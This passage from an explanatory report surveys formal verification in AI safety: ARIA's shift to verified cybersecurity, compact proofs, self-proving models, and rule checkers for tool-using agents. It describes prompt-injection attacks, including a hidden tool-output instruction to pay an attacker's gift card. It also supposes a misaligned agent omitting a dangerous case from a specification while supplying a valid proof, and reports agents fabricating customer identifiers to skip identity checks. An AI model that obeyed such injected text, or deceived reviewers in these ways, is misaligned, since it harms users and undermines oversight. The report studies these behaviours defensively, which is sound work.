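But the agent found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n+24$ bytes. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap round to zero at $2^{64}$, so a file with a stated size of $2^{64}-1$ bytes makes the runtime reserve only 23 bytes. The program then writes past the end of the reserved memory. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger this. The agent also crashed the part of the program that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. Fifteen years earlier, testers of the CompCert compiler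 had also found bugs only in the parts that the proof didn't cover.

### The predictions of 2024, two years on

The defenders were right about the labour of proof, which fell dramatically within two years without superintelligence. General-purpose models did much of the work. This also weakens Dickson's argument about expert hours, because formal proof was still slow and rare after decades of expert effort, and that changed very quickly once cheap, tireless help at roughly expert level became available.

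AI's help with writing proofs may have come too late for some threats but not others. Anthropic's researchers write that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software, so AI learned to attack software at about the same time as it learned to write proofs. ARIA responded by turning its programme towards cybersecurity.

Dickson was mostly right about where the difficulty would remain. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who verify software professionally, say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They discuss a developer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise some of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but add that it doesn't show whether the code is correct.

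He was too pessimistic about specifications for software. Lahiri describes a system that turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, then produced verified code from them. Specifications written by language models also caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. In both cases, people had already described what the software was supposed to do, either in a standard or in the code's documentation.

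Researchers have made no comparable progress on world models of physical systems. The models used in the 2026 successes describe processors, memory and programming languages, which people designed and documented. For physical systems, the 2026 neural-network verification competition still used problems with six variables or fewer, and ARIA's trials have produced no certified controller. Tegmark conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to export more of what they have learned as readable, provable code, but nobody has yet done this for a power grid or a river.

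Part of the reason is that a world model has no equivalent of the proof checker. A computer checks Lean proofs, so an AI can make thousands of attempts in a day. Engineers need about six hours of readings to get a good estimate of how often the water tank's level rises. An AI could propose a thousand better models of the tank in that time, but it would still have to wait for the readings to check them.

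## Why Safeguarded AI turned to cybersecurity (2025–2026)

By late 2025, general-purpose models were improving so quickly that ARIA no longer saw much reason to pay to develop its own. ARIA had originally planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop AI that would write models, find proofs and train controllers. It had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

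In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before the application deadline, he told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could stop so late.

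ARIA moved the money to the mathematical languages, proof checker and interfaces, which it had always intended to publish. Dalrymple hoped AI companies would train their models on these tools, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. The next generation of models would then be better at using them. In 2024 he had wanted the machine-learning work kept secret by default, under a board that weighed the risks of each release. Under the new plan, much of that training would happen at companies where such a board has no authority.

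### The hypothesis that failed

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its trials, in which a few teams would have built safeguarded products for fields such as energy and supply chains. It let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few of them.

According to ARIA's programme page, faster AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can help with both beneficial and harmful work.) ARIA had wanted the trials to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. A grid operator, for example, would receive a controller that had passed verification, but would never deal directly with the model that produced it. This reduces the danger only if people who want help with an attack can't easily get direct access to an equally capable model elsewhere.

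ARIA cancelled the trials that would have tested the three sceptical claims Dalrymple set out to refute in 2024, so the dispute remains open. ARIA doesn't say that events have confirmed any of those claims.

### The change of director

After almost three years in charge, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal, since ARIA's directors typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start.

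It is unclear whether she still directs the programme. ARIA's programme page listed her as director on 15 October 2026, but by 23 November ARIA had removed her from its staff list. On 2 December the list still had no director, and ARIA had not explained the change or named a successor. A vacancy would matter more here than in most grant programmes, because ARIA's staff must approve a new target for every cybersecurity team every eight weeks.

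### What the second thesis keeps

In May 2026 Ammann set out the new direction in a second programme thesis. She wrote that the programme was changing because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would now try to make society more resilient to AI instead of building a consensus on how to deploy it.

The second reason undermines the strategic bet behind the original programme. On Dalrymple's 2024 figures, restraint pays only for a player that is at least 57% sure of its rival's restraint. If it is only 30% sure, the average payoffs are

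$$\text{restraint: }0.3\times0.66+0.7\times0.08\approx0.25,\qquad \text{free use: }0.3\times0.51+0.7\times0.28\approx0.35$$

Verified software is useful even if rivals don't cooperate. A hospital with a more secure server is better protected whatever other companies and countries do with their AI.

The goals for the modelling language have changed much less. ARIA did not change the theory teams' contracts, funding or objectives, and Ammann still wants a common mathematical basis for many kinds of model. The models may have infinitely many states, provided that the set of states is σ-compact, which roughly means that a sequence of bounded pieces can cover it. For example, the ranges from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on together cover every real number.

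Specifications would still limit the probability of harm, and certificates would still include the supermartingales used for the water tank. One of Ammann's examples also keeps the comparison with an AI that does nothing, although that comparison has problems when applied to a power grid.

The larger change is in the software around the language, which ARIA now wants to design for large numbers of AI agents. Ammann describes a database that can require a proof before it accepts a change. Suppose one agent alters the water-tank model to let the level rise by two a minute, while another finishes a proof that assumes a rise of at most one a minute. An ordinary version-control system could combine the two changes without warning because they are in different files. The planned database would report a conflict and identify the assumption that no longer holds.

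A small program would check the agents' proofs, but Ammann still lists the agents' alignment among her open questions. She writes that the benefit people can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable. It is also asking whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

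The new plan depends on the agents' good behaviour because they will also help write the models and specifications. An agent with aims of its own could leave out a dangerous case and then supply a valid proof. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to limit the AI assistants that draft models to roughly human ability. In the new plan, fleets of agents work far faster than people can follow, and reviewers rely on better interfaces to show them the decisions that matter. The new plan therefore depends more on the agents' good behaviour than the first one did.

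### Verified software under attack

In the November interview, Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of the connections in these systems used to run over dedicated wires but now use the internet. ARIA's call for proposals, published on 20 May 2026, was broader. It offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify security software, and one independent red team to attack it.

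ARIA then funded eight projects with £22 million. Its programme page mentions only two of their targets: containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. More projects may follow, since Innovate UK Business Connect lists a further round with decisions due on 30 November.

The call's examples, which are not necessarily among the funded projects, show more clearly what ARIA wants verified. One is a control program for WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between devices. The program decides which devices may find and contact each other. A team would have to prove that only approved devices get this access, including after someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. Under the threat model, an attacker can tamper with the program's messages and take over one approved device.

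If an employee reports a stolen laptop at noon, every other device should refuse to connect to it, but a device that is offline at noon still has the old list of approved devices. The specification has to cover what that device may do before it receives the new list. The proof would also assume that the organisation identifies its users correctly. The theorem would still be true if a manager approved an attacker's laptop by mistake and the attacker got in.

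Another example is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. A team would begin with the code that reads incoming data and checks logins, and might eventually verify a complete replacement server. The team would assume that an attacker who hasn't logged in can send any sequence of bytes. Unlike the traffic model in which any driver may swerve, this over-approximation barely limits the system's usefulness, because a server can reject bad messages and still do its job.

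Each project runs in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, the blue team builds a component and proves its key security properties, under a stated threat model. The red team can watch this work.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component and reports what it tried.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

The schedule runs from September 2026 to November 2027, long enough for about seven sprints. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people. Four people can do a little under half a person-year of work in a six-week sprint. The original proof of seL4 took 20.5 person-years, so to complete a proof of that size in one sprint, they would need AI to make them more than 40 times as productive. ARIA expects teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 per sprint for computing.

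The red team also has to look for gaps in the specification and the threat model. It has one week, compared with six in HACMS. When ARIA issued the call, it expected the red team to handle three to five blue teams at once, but it later funded eight projects. Surviving one of these attacks would therefore be weaker evidence than surviving the HACMS tests, unless AI makes the attackers much faster. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for mistakes after the week ends.

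In the call, ARIA argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that only send data to a computer. It argues that these attackers have a limited set of options, and that they have nothing left to exploit if a proof keeps the program within its specification. But ARIA acknowledges that specifications may be incomplete and that an attacker can still exploit any layer below the verified one, such as the compiler or the processor. Its definition of pure cyber also excludes tricking employees, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of attacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost.

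People also have to install the new software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, cost and lack of adoption as the main barriers. It predicts that AI will help with many of them, but that organisational inertia will persist for some time. ARIA therefore judges teams partly on their plans for deployment. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment or sale within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly.

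### Retreat or urgency

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI could reasonably call the turn to cybersecurity a retreat. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's doubts were about models of the open world, and a server that receives only bytes avoids most of that problem. ARIA also left verified software out of the 2024 trials because people in AI already accepted its value, but has since made it the programme's main demonstration.

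ARIA says the programme turned to cybersecurity because it needs results sooner. Dalrymple says AI may change society earlier than he had assumed, and experiments in information technology give much faster feedback. A red team can attack a new server within a week, while testing an electricity grid in every season may take a year. In SoTA Letters, Ammann adds that AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each fix. Proofs could rule out whole classes of bugs in advance.

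The documents support ARIA's account of its motives. None reports that a proof about a physical system had failed, and ARIA put the £18 million into tools that people could also use for physical systems. Ammann's thesis keeps energy, transport, medical devices and scientific models as later targets, once the tools are good enough.

Whatever the motive, the programme is now unlikely to settle whether guarantees work outside software. It ends in late 2027, and Ammann left open whether ARIA would invite another round of applications that year. A team that started then would have less than a year to model a power grid, verify a controller and persuade an operator to use it.

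## Uses of formal methods in AI safety outside the guaranteed-safe framework

Researchers have also found ways to apply formal verification to AI without modelling the AI's surroundings, much as a team can verify a login server without modelling its users. Some prove facts about a network's calculations or about a single answer. Others check the requests an agent sends to other software, or which program a chip is running.

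### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The proofs in the neural-network verification competition mostly cover a single image and others close to it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

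There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as tasks get larger. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the networks find the answer. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each item in the input a weight. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the input is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 still gets 53% of the weight.

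Knowing this, they could cover many inputs with one check. For the input 12, 50, 31, 8, the proof checks only simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most three different values, such as 12, 50, 12, 8 and 31, 50, 31, 8. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. Further shortcuts replace parts of the network with approximations.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
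|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate parts of the network too | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use a cheaper approximation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

All four rows describe the same networks, so the lower figures reflect weaker proofs, not worse performance. The proof has to hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. If 100 errors of size 1 are equally likely to push up or down, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof must cover a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention weights, the resulting bound was useless, though the real errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

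*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, a follow-up that Gross helped write, aims to remove the need for a person to write a new proof for each network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity in all its layers with a single list of features. The proof then bounds the error $\varepsilon_l$ of this description layer by layer:

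$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Here $K_l$ limits how much layer $l$ can magnify an earlier error, and $\delta_l$ is the error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, roughly a thousand times the error after the first layer. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of one type but no meaningful bound for the whole model.

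Guy Katz, who worked on Reluplex, has applied verification more directly to interpretability. Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network thought to produce that behaviour, and they usually test it on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. On standard vision models, they found that tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the full network.

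They also show that a circuit can easily seem minimal when it still has parts that could be removed. Suppose three parts compute $y$, $x$ and $x$, and the network combines them so that the two copies of $x$ cancel. Removing either copy alone breaks the result, so all three parts seem necessary, but removing both copies leaves the right answer, $y$.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can also test explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. That may be their best use for now, because a proof of accuracy needs a correct answer for every input. Finding the largest of four numbers meets that requirement, but most requests to a chatbot don't.

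### Models that prove each answer

A user who has a proof of one answer doesn't need a proof about the whole network. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each result to a simple hand-written checker.

For 30 and 42 the answer is 6. The network also supplies the numbers 3 and −2, and the checker confirms two things. First, 6 divides both 30 and 42. Second,

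$$3\times30-2\times42=6$$

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the network output 3 as the answer, no pair of numbers would pass, because every combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

The network proved 60.3% of its answers after training on finished proofs, and 78.3% after further trial and error with the checker. When the training examples also included intermediate steps, it gave the right answer 98.6% of the time and proved it 96.0% of the time. An ordinary network of the same size was right 99.8% of the time, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong. The user of the self-proving network can discard the 4% without a valid proof and rely on the rest.

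Some claims are easier to prove through questions and answers. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball, and someone claims the balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can't see a difference has an even chance of guessing right each time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is about one in a million. Goldwasser helped invent these "interactive proofs" in the 1980s, and the theory of self-proving models covers any task that has an interactive proof.

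Each task still needs its own checker and, so far, its own trained model. A proof assistant reduces the need for separate checkers, because one checker covers every statement that people can write in its language. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead studies checkers that are themselves trained networks. According to the paper, compact proofs give stronger guarantees but don't yet scale to the problems it considers.

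Amit and colleagues say that a version of their trial-and-error method has become a common way to train large language models. But a model trained with a checker can still give wrong answers after training, so its users get a guarantee only if they also run a sound checker on its answers.

### Rules for an agent's actions

AI agents act mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "cancel reservation RES123". A program can check each call against a set of rules before it takes effect, without analysing the network that produced it. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing these rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, as in "when the agent makes a payment, if the amount exceeds a limit, ask the user".

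A rule that checks one tool call at a time can miss a harmful sequence of calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction planted in an email can lead an agent through several calls that each seem ordinary. Newer systems therefore use temporal logic, as the Berkeley group did for cars, so that a rule can refer to earlier calls.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote such rules in Lean. LeanGuard allows a call only if some rule permits it, no rule forbids it and it meets every requirement that applies. It refuses the call if information is missing. In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to put the price difference on an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.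 It accepts confirmation only through a separate trusted screen, so hidden text stating that the customer agreed doesn't count.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's checking program applies the rules exactly as written, so individual tool calls need no new proof. They tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents made at least 33 forbidden tool calls without LeanGuard, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it told them which rule they had broken, a drop small enough to be due to chance. When LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, they completed 68.9%.

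LeanGuard made a much larger difference on a second test, which included deliberate attacks:

| | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the user's instructions that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks hidden in other data that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. This restriction also inflates the protection figures, since nobody can trick an agent into making a harmful change if it can't make any. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely needed changes. On these tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the agents still completed 75% of legitimate tasks.

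LeanGuard can't stop harm contained in the agent's messages to the user. In customer service and travel, attacks aimed at this kind of harm still succeeded in 30.2% of cases, compared with 41.0% without a guard.

Refusing a call can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan first and uses Dafny to check the plan against the rules. One rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the passenger hasn't already taken any of the flights. A plan that skips this check fails before the agent acts. The plan can also include later duties, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor still checks every call, because the agent may depart from its plan.

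The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested, completed.

| Tasks | No guard, including tasks that broke a rule | No guard, no rule broken | Soteria, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues found no violations in 207 tasks with any of the four models. This was almost inevitable, because the monitor enforced the same rules that they used to count violations, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The completion rates are better evidence that plans help. But of 43 tasks with files and documents, Opus finished only 8 with Soteria, compared with 13 without a guard. It broke a rule in 8 of those 13.

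It took He and colleagues a few hours to write the 24 to 41 rules for each set of tasks. With Opus, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 without a guard to $0.80, mainly because it makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had much less success using a language model as the checker. They ran two fairly small models on similar airline and shop tasks. In most settings, the agents completed under 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, though the checker intervened in up to 94% of conversations. The abstract instead describes the 94% as a share of forbidden actions. After an intervention, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks. Many violations involved made-up customer identifiers, which let the agent skip the identity check. The system was also lenient, letting an action through after three failed attempts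 to revise it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* repeats these figures to argue that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that a task gets done safely. That is true, but with better models and exact rules, blocking can reduce the number of completed tasks only slightly, or even increase it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few short Python checks increased the number of completed tasks, because one wrong change to a database can make the rest of a task impossible.

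Other rules depend on where data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and keeps the untrusted label on anything derived from untrusted data. If a stranger's email contains a bank account number, a rule can block any payment to that account. FIDES can also hide the email's text from the agent and give it only a placeholder. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a person has to approve only the tool calls that fail the rules.

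This protection depends on correct labels. In its tests, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it must decide for itself which sources to trust.

### Tying a proof to a machine

Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power each uses to train an AI system, and one has a valid proof that its data-centre software enforces the limit. An inspector from the other country still needs to know which software the data centre is running. As Andrew Dickson objects, a valid proof doesn't establish "that the machine described by the proof is *this* machine". His objection applies to the chips as well as the software.

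Nora Ammann's reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was to use cryptography. The usual method, called remote attestation, works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The inspector sends a fresh random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old reply.
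4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software in the proof.

This answers Dickson on software, because changing even one instruction would change the fingerprint. It doesn't answer him on hardware, because a doctored chip could sign the approved fingerprint while running something else. Ammann refers to flexHEG, a proposal for hardware that can enforce agreed rules on AI chips, but inspectors would have to trust that hardware too. The tamper sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed address the same problem.

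With attestation, the inspector therefore has to establish that certain chips are genuine instead of examining a whole data centre's software. That is still difficult when the owner is a rival state with years of physical access to the chips. The inspector also learns nothing about machines the owner hasn't declared.

ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* funds eleven early projects on verifying physical objects, initially with up to £500,000 each. Two aim to make "physical unclonable functions", which are objects whose random fine structure is extremely hard to copy. One uses quantum dots and the other uses random DNA. A manufacturer could record how such an object responds to many tests, and an inspector could later repeat some of them. If a copy had a 50% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing 20 would be about one in a million. None of the eleven projects concerns AI chips. A marker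 of this kind would identify a chip but would not show that its design is safe.

### Explicit claims without a full proof

Hypothesis, the testing library that Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains, shares some methods with formal verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he distinguishes properties, which should always hold, from a specification, which describes what a system does. Hypothesis tests properties directly on the program, without a specification. He estimates that about a million developers use the library.

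For a compression program, a developer might write:

```
@given(binary())
def test_round_trip(data):
    assert decompress(compress(data)) == data
```

Hypothesis then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it searches for a simpler input that fails in the same way. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, 100 random inputs have about a 10% chance of triggering it, and 5,000 have about a 99% chance. Random testing will almost certainly miss a bug that affects a single 64-bit number unless the tool is designed to try extreme values.

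This is the property that Claude proved for zlib. Developers can later prove a property they first wrote for a test, as happened with the fuzz tests in Anthropic's project. They can also test a language model this way without defining a correct answer. They might require that a model advising on loans give the same advice when only the applicant's name changes. Failures show the developers what to fix, but a run without failures doesn't prove that the property always holds.

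A safety case is a written argument that breaks a claim about a whole system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim might be that a shop's AI agent won't give refunds against company policy. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases, and Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about trained networks come from this tradition.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
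|---|---|---|
| Every refund request goes through the checker | Tests and code review | 1% |
| The checker applies the written rules correctly | A proof like LeanGuard's | Almost 0 |
| The written rules match company policy | Review by staff | 10% |
| The database describes each order correctly | Past records | 5% |

The doubts add up to 16%, so the shop can be at least 84% confident that all four claims are true. If it had only tested the checker, and put the chance of an error in it at 5%, that figure would be 79%. The proof therefore adds five percentage points, and the shop would now gain more from a second review of its rules than from further proof. The other three claims closely match the assumptions that Sankar and colleagues list for LeanGuard.

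A safety case can cover things nobody knows how to formalise, such as staff training. Its weakness is that people choose the percentages and may leave out a claim. No program can check the whole argument the way Lean checks a proof.

### Theorems about learning agents

Vanessa Kosoy's work, which ARIA funded while Dalrymple ran its programme, is more abstract. She looks for theorems about every agent that learns in a certain way, rather than about one trained network. Many of these theorems prove upper limits on an agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than it would have under the best available policy.

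In Kosoy's approach, called infra-Bayesianism, a theory can describe part of an environment and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent can bet on or skip each digit in a long sequence of zeros and ones, winning 1 for a correct bet and losing 1 for a wrong one. Every second digit is 0, and the rest follow no pattern the agent can find. An ordinary Bayesian agent weighs theories that give a probability for every digit, and perhaps none of them is right. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the theory "every second digit is 0", represented as a set of probability distributions. It judges each bet by the distribution that is worst for that bet, so it bets on every second digit and skips the others.

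This policy earns 500 over 1,000 digits. If the agent makes 20 wrong bets instead of right ones while learning the pattern, its regret is 40. A good learning method keeps regret growing more slowly than the sequence, so the average regret per digit approaches zero.

Leaving part of a theory unspecified is a form of nondeterminism, and Ammann names infra-Bayesian probability as one way to include nondeterminism in a world model.

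Learning from mistakes doesn't work if one of them is fatal, as with the doors in Bengio's example. In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that can hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids irreversible mistakes. Her theorem covers only finite numbers of theories, states and actions. Like the result about Russell's off-switch robot, it doesn't show whether a trained network behaves like the agent it describes.

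### What has to be modelled

None of these approaches requires a description of everything an AI system might affect, but each requires a description of something.

| Approach | What someone has to describe | What it has reached so far | Verification skills it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | The network, its inputs and the right answers | One-layer transformers, and single layers of a 33-million-parameter model | Bounding errors and structuring long proofs |
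| Self-proving models | What counts as a correct answer | A 6.3-million-parameter network with one task | Designing small, sound checkers |
| Rules for agents | The tools, the database and the rules | Agents built on large commercial models | Temporal logic, monitors and specifications |
| Attestation | The approved software, the chip and its attackers | Software of any size, on hardware that people must trust | Threat models and hardware verification |
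| Property-based testing | A property and a way to generate inputs | Any program that people can run many times | Finding properties that should always hold |
| Safety cases | Every claim in the argument | Whole systems, including the people who run them | Stating assumptions |
| Theory of learning agents | An ideal agent and a class of environments | Mathematical agents only | Reasoning about probability and nondeterminism |

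Verification specialists could probably contribute soonest to rules for agents. The work uses what they already know, and people designed the tools and databases that agents use, so these can be described exactly. The rules also don't depend on how the network works, so they apply to commercial models that no network verifier can analyse.

For the same reason, the rules cover only part of an agent's behavior. An airline can require a check before every cancellation, but has no comparable rule for whether the agent gave the passenger good advice. Compact proofs might eventually cover more of what a model does, since they start from its internal workings. A verification specialist would have to learn interpretability before working on them, and the field would need a way to keep small errors from adding up until the proof is no longer useful.
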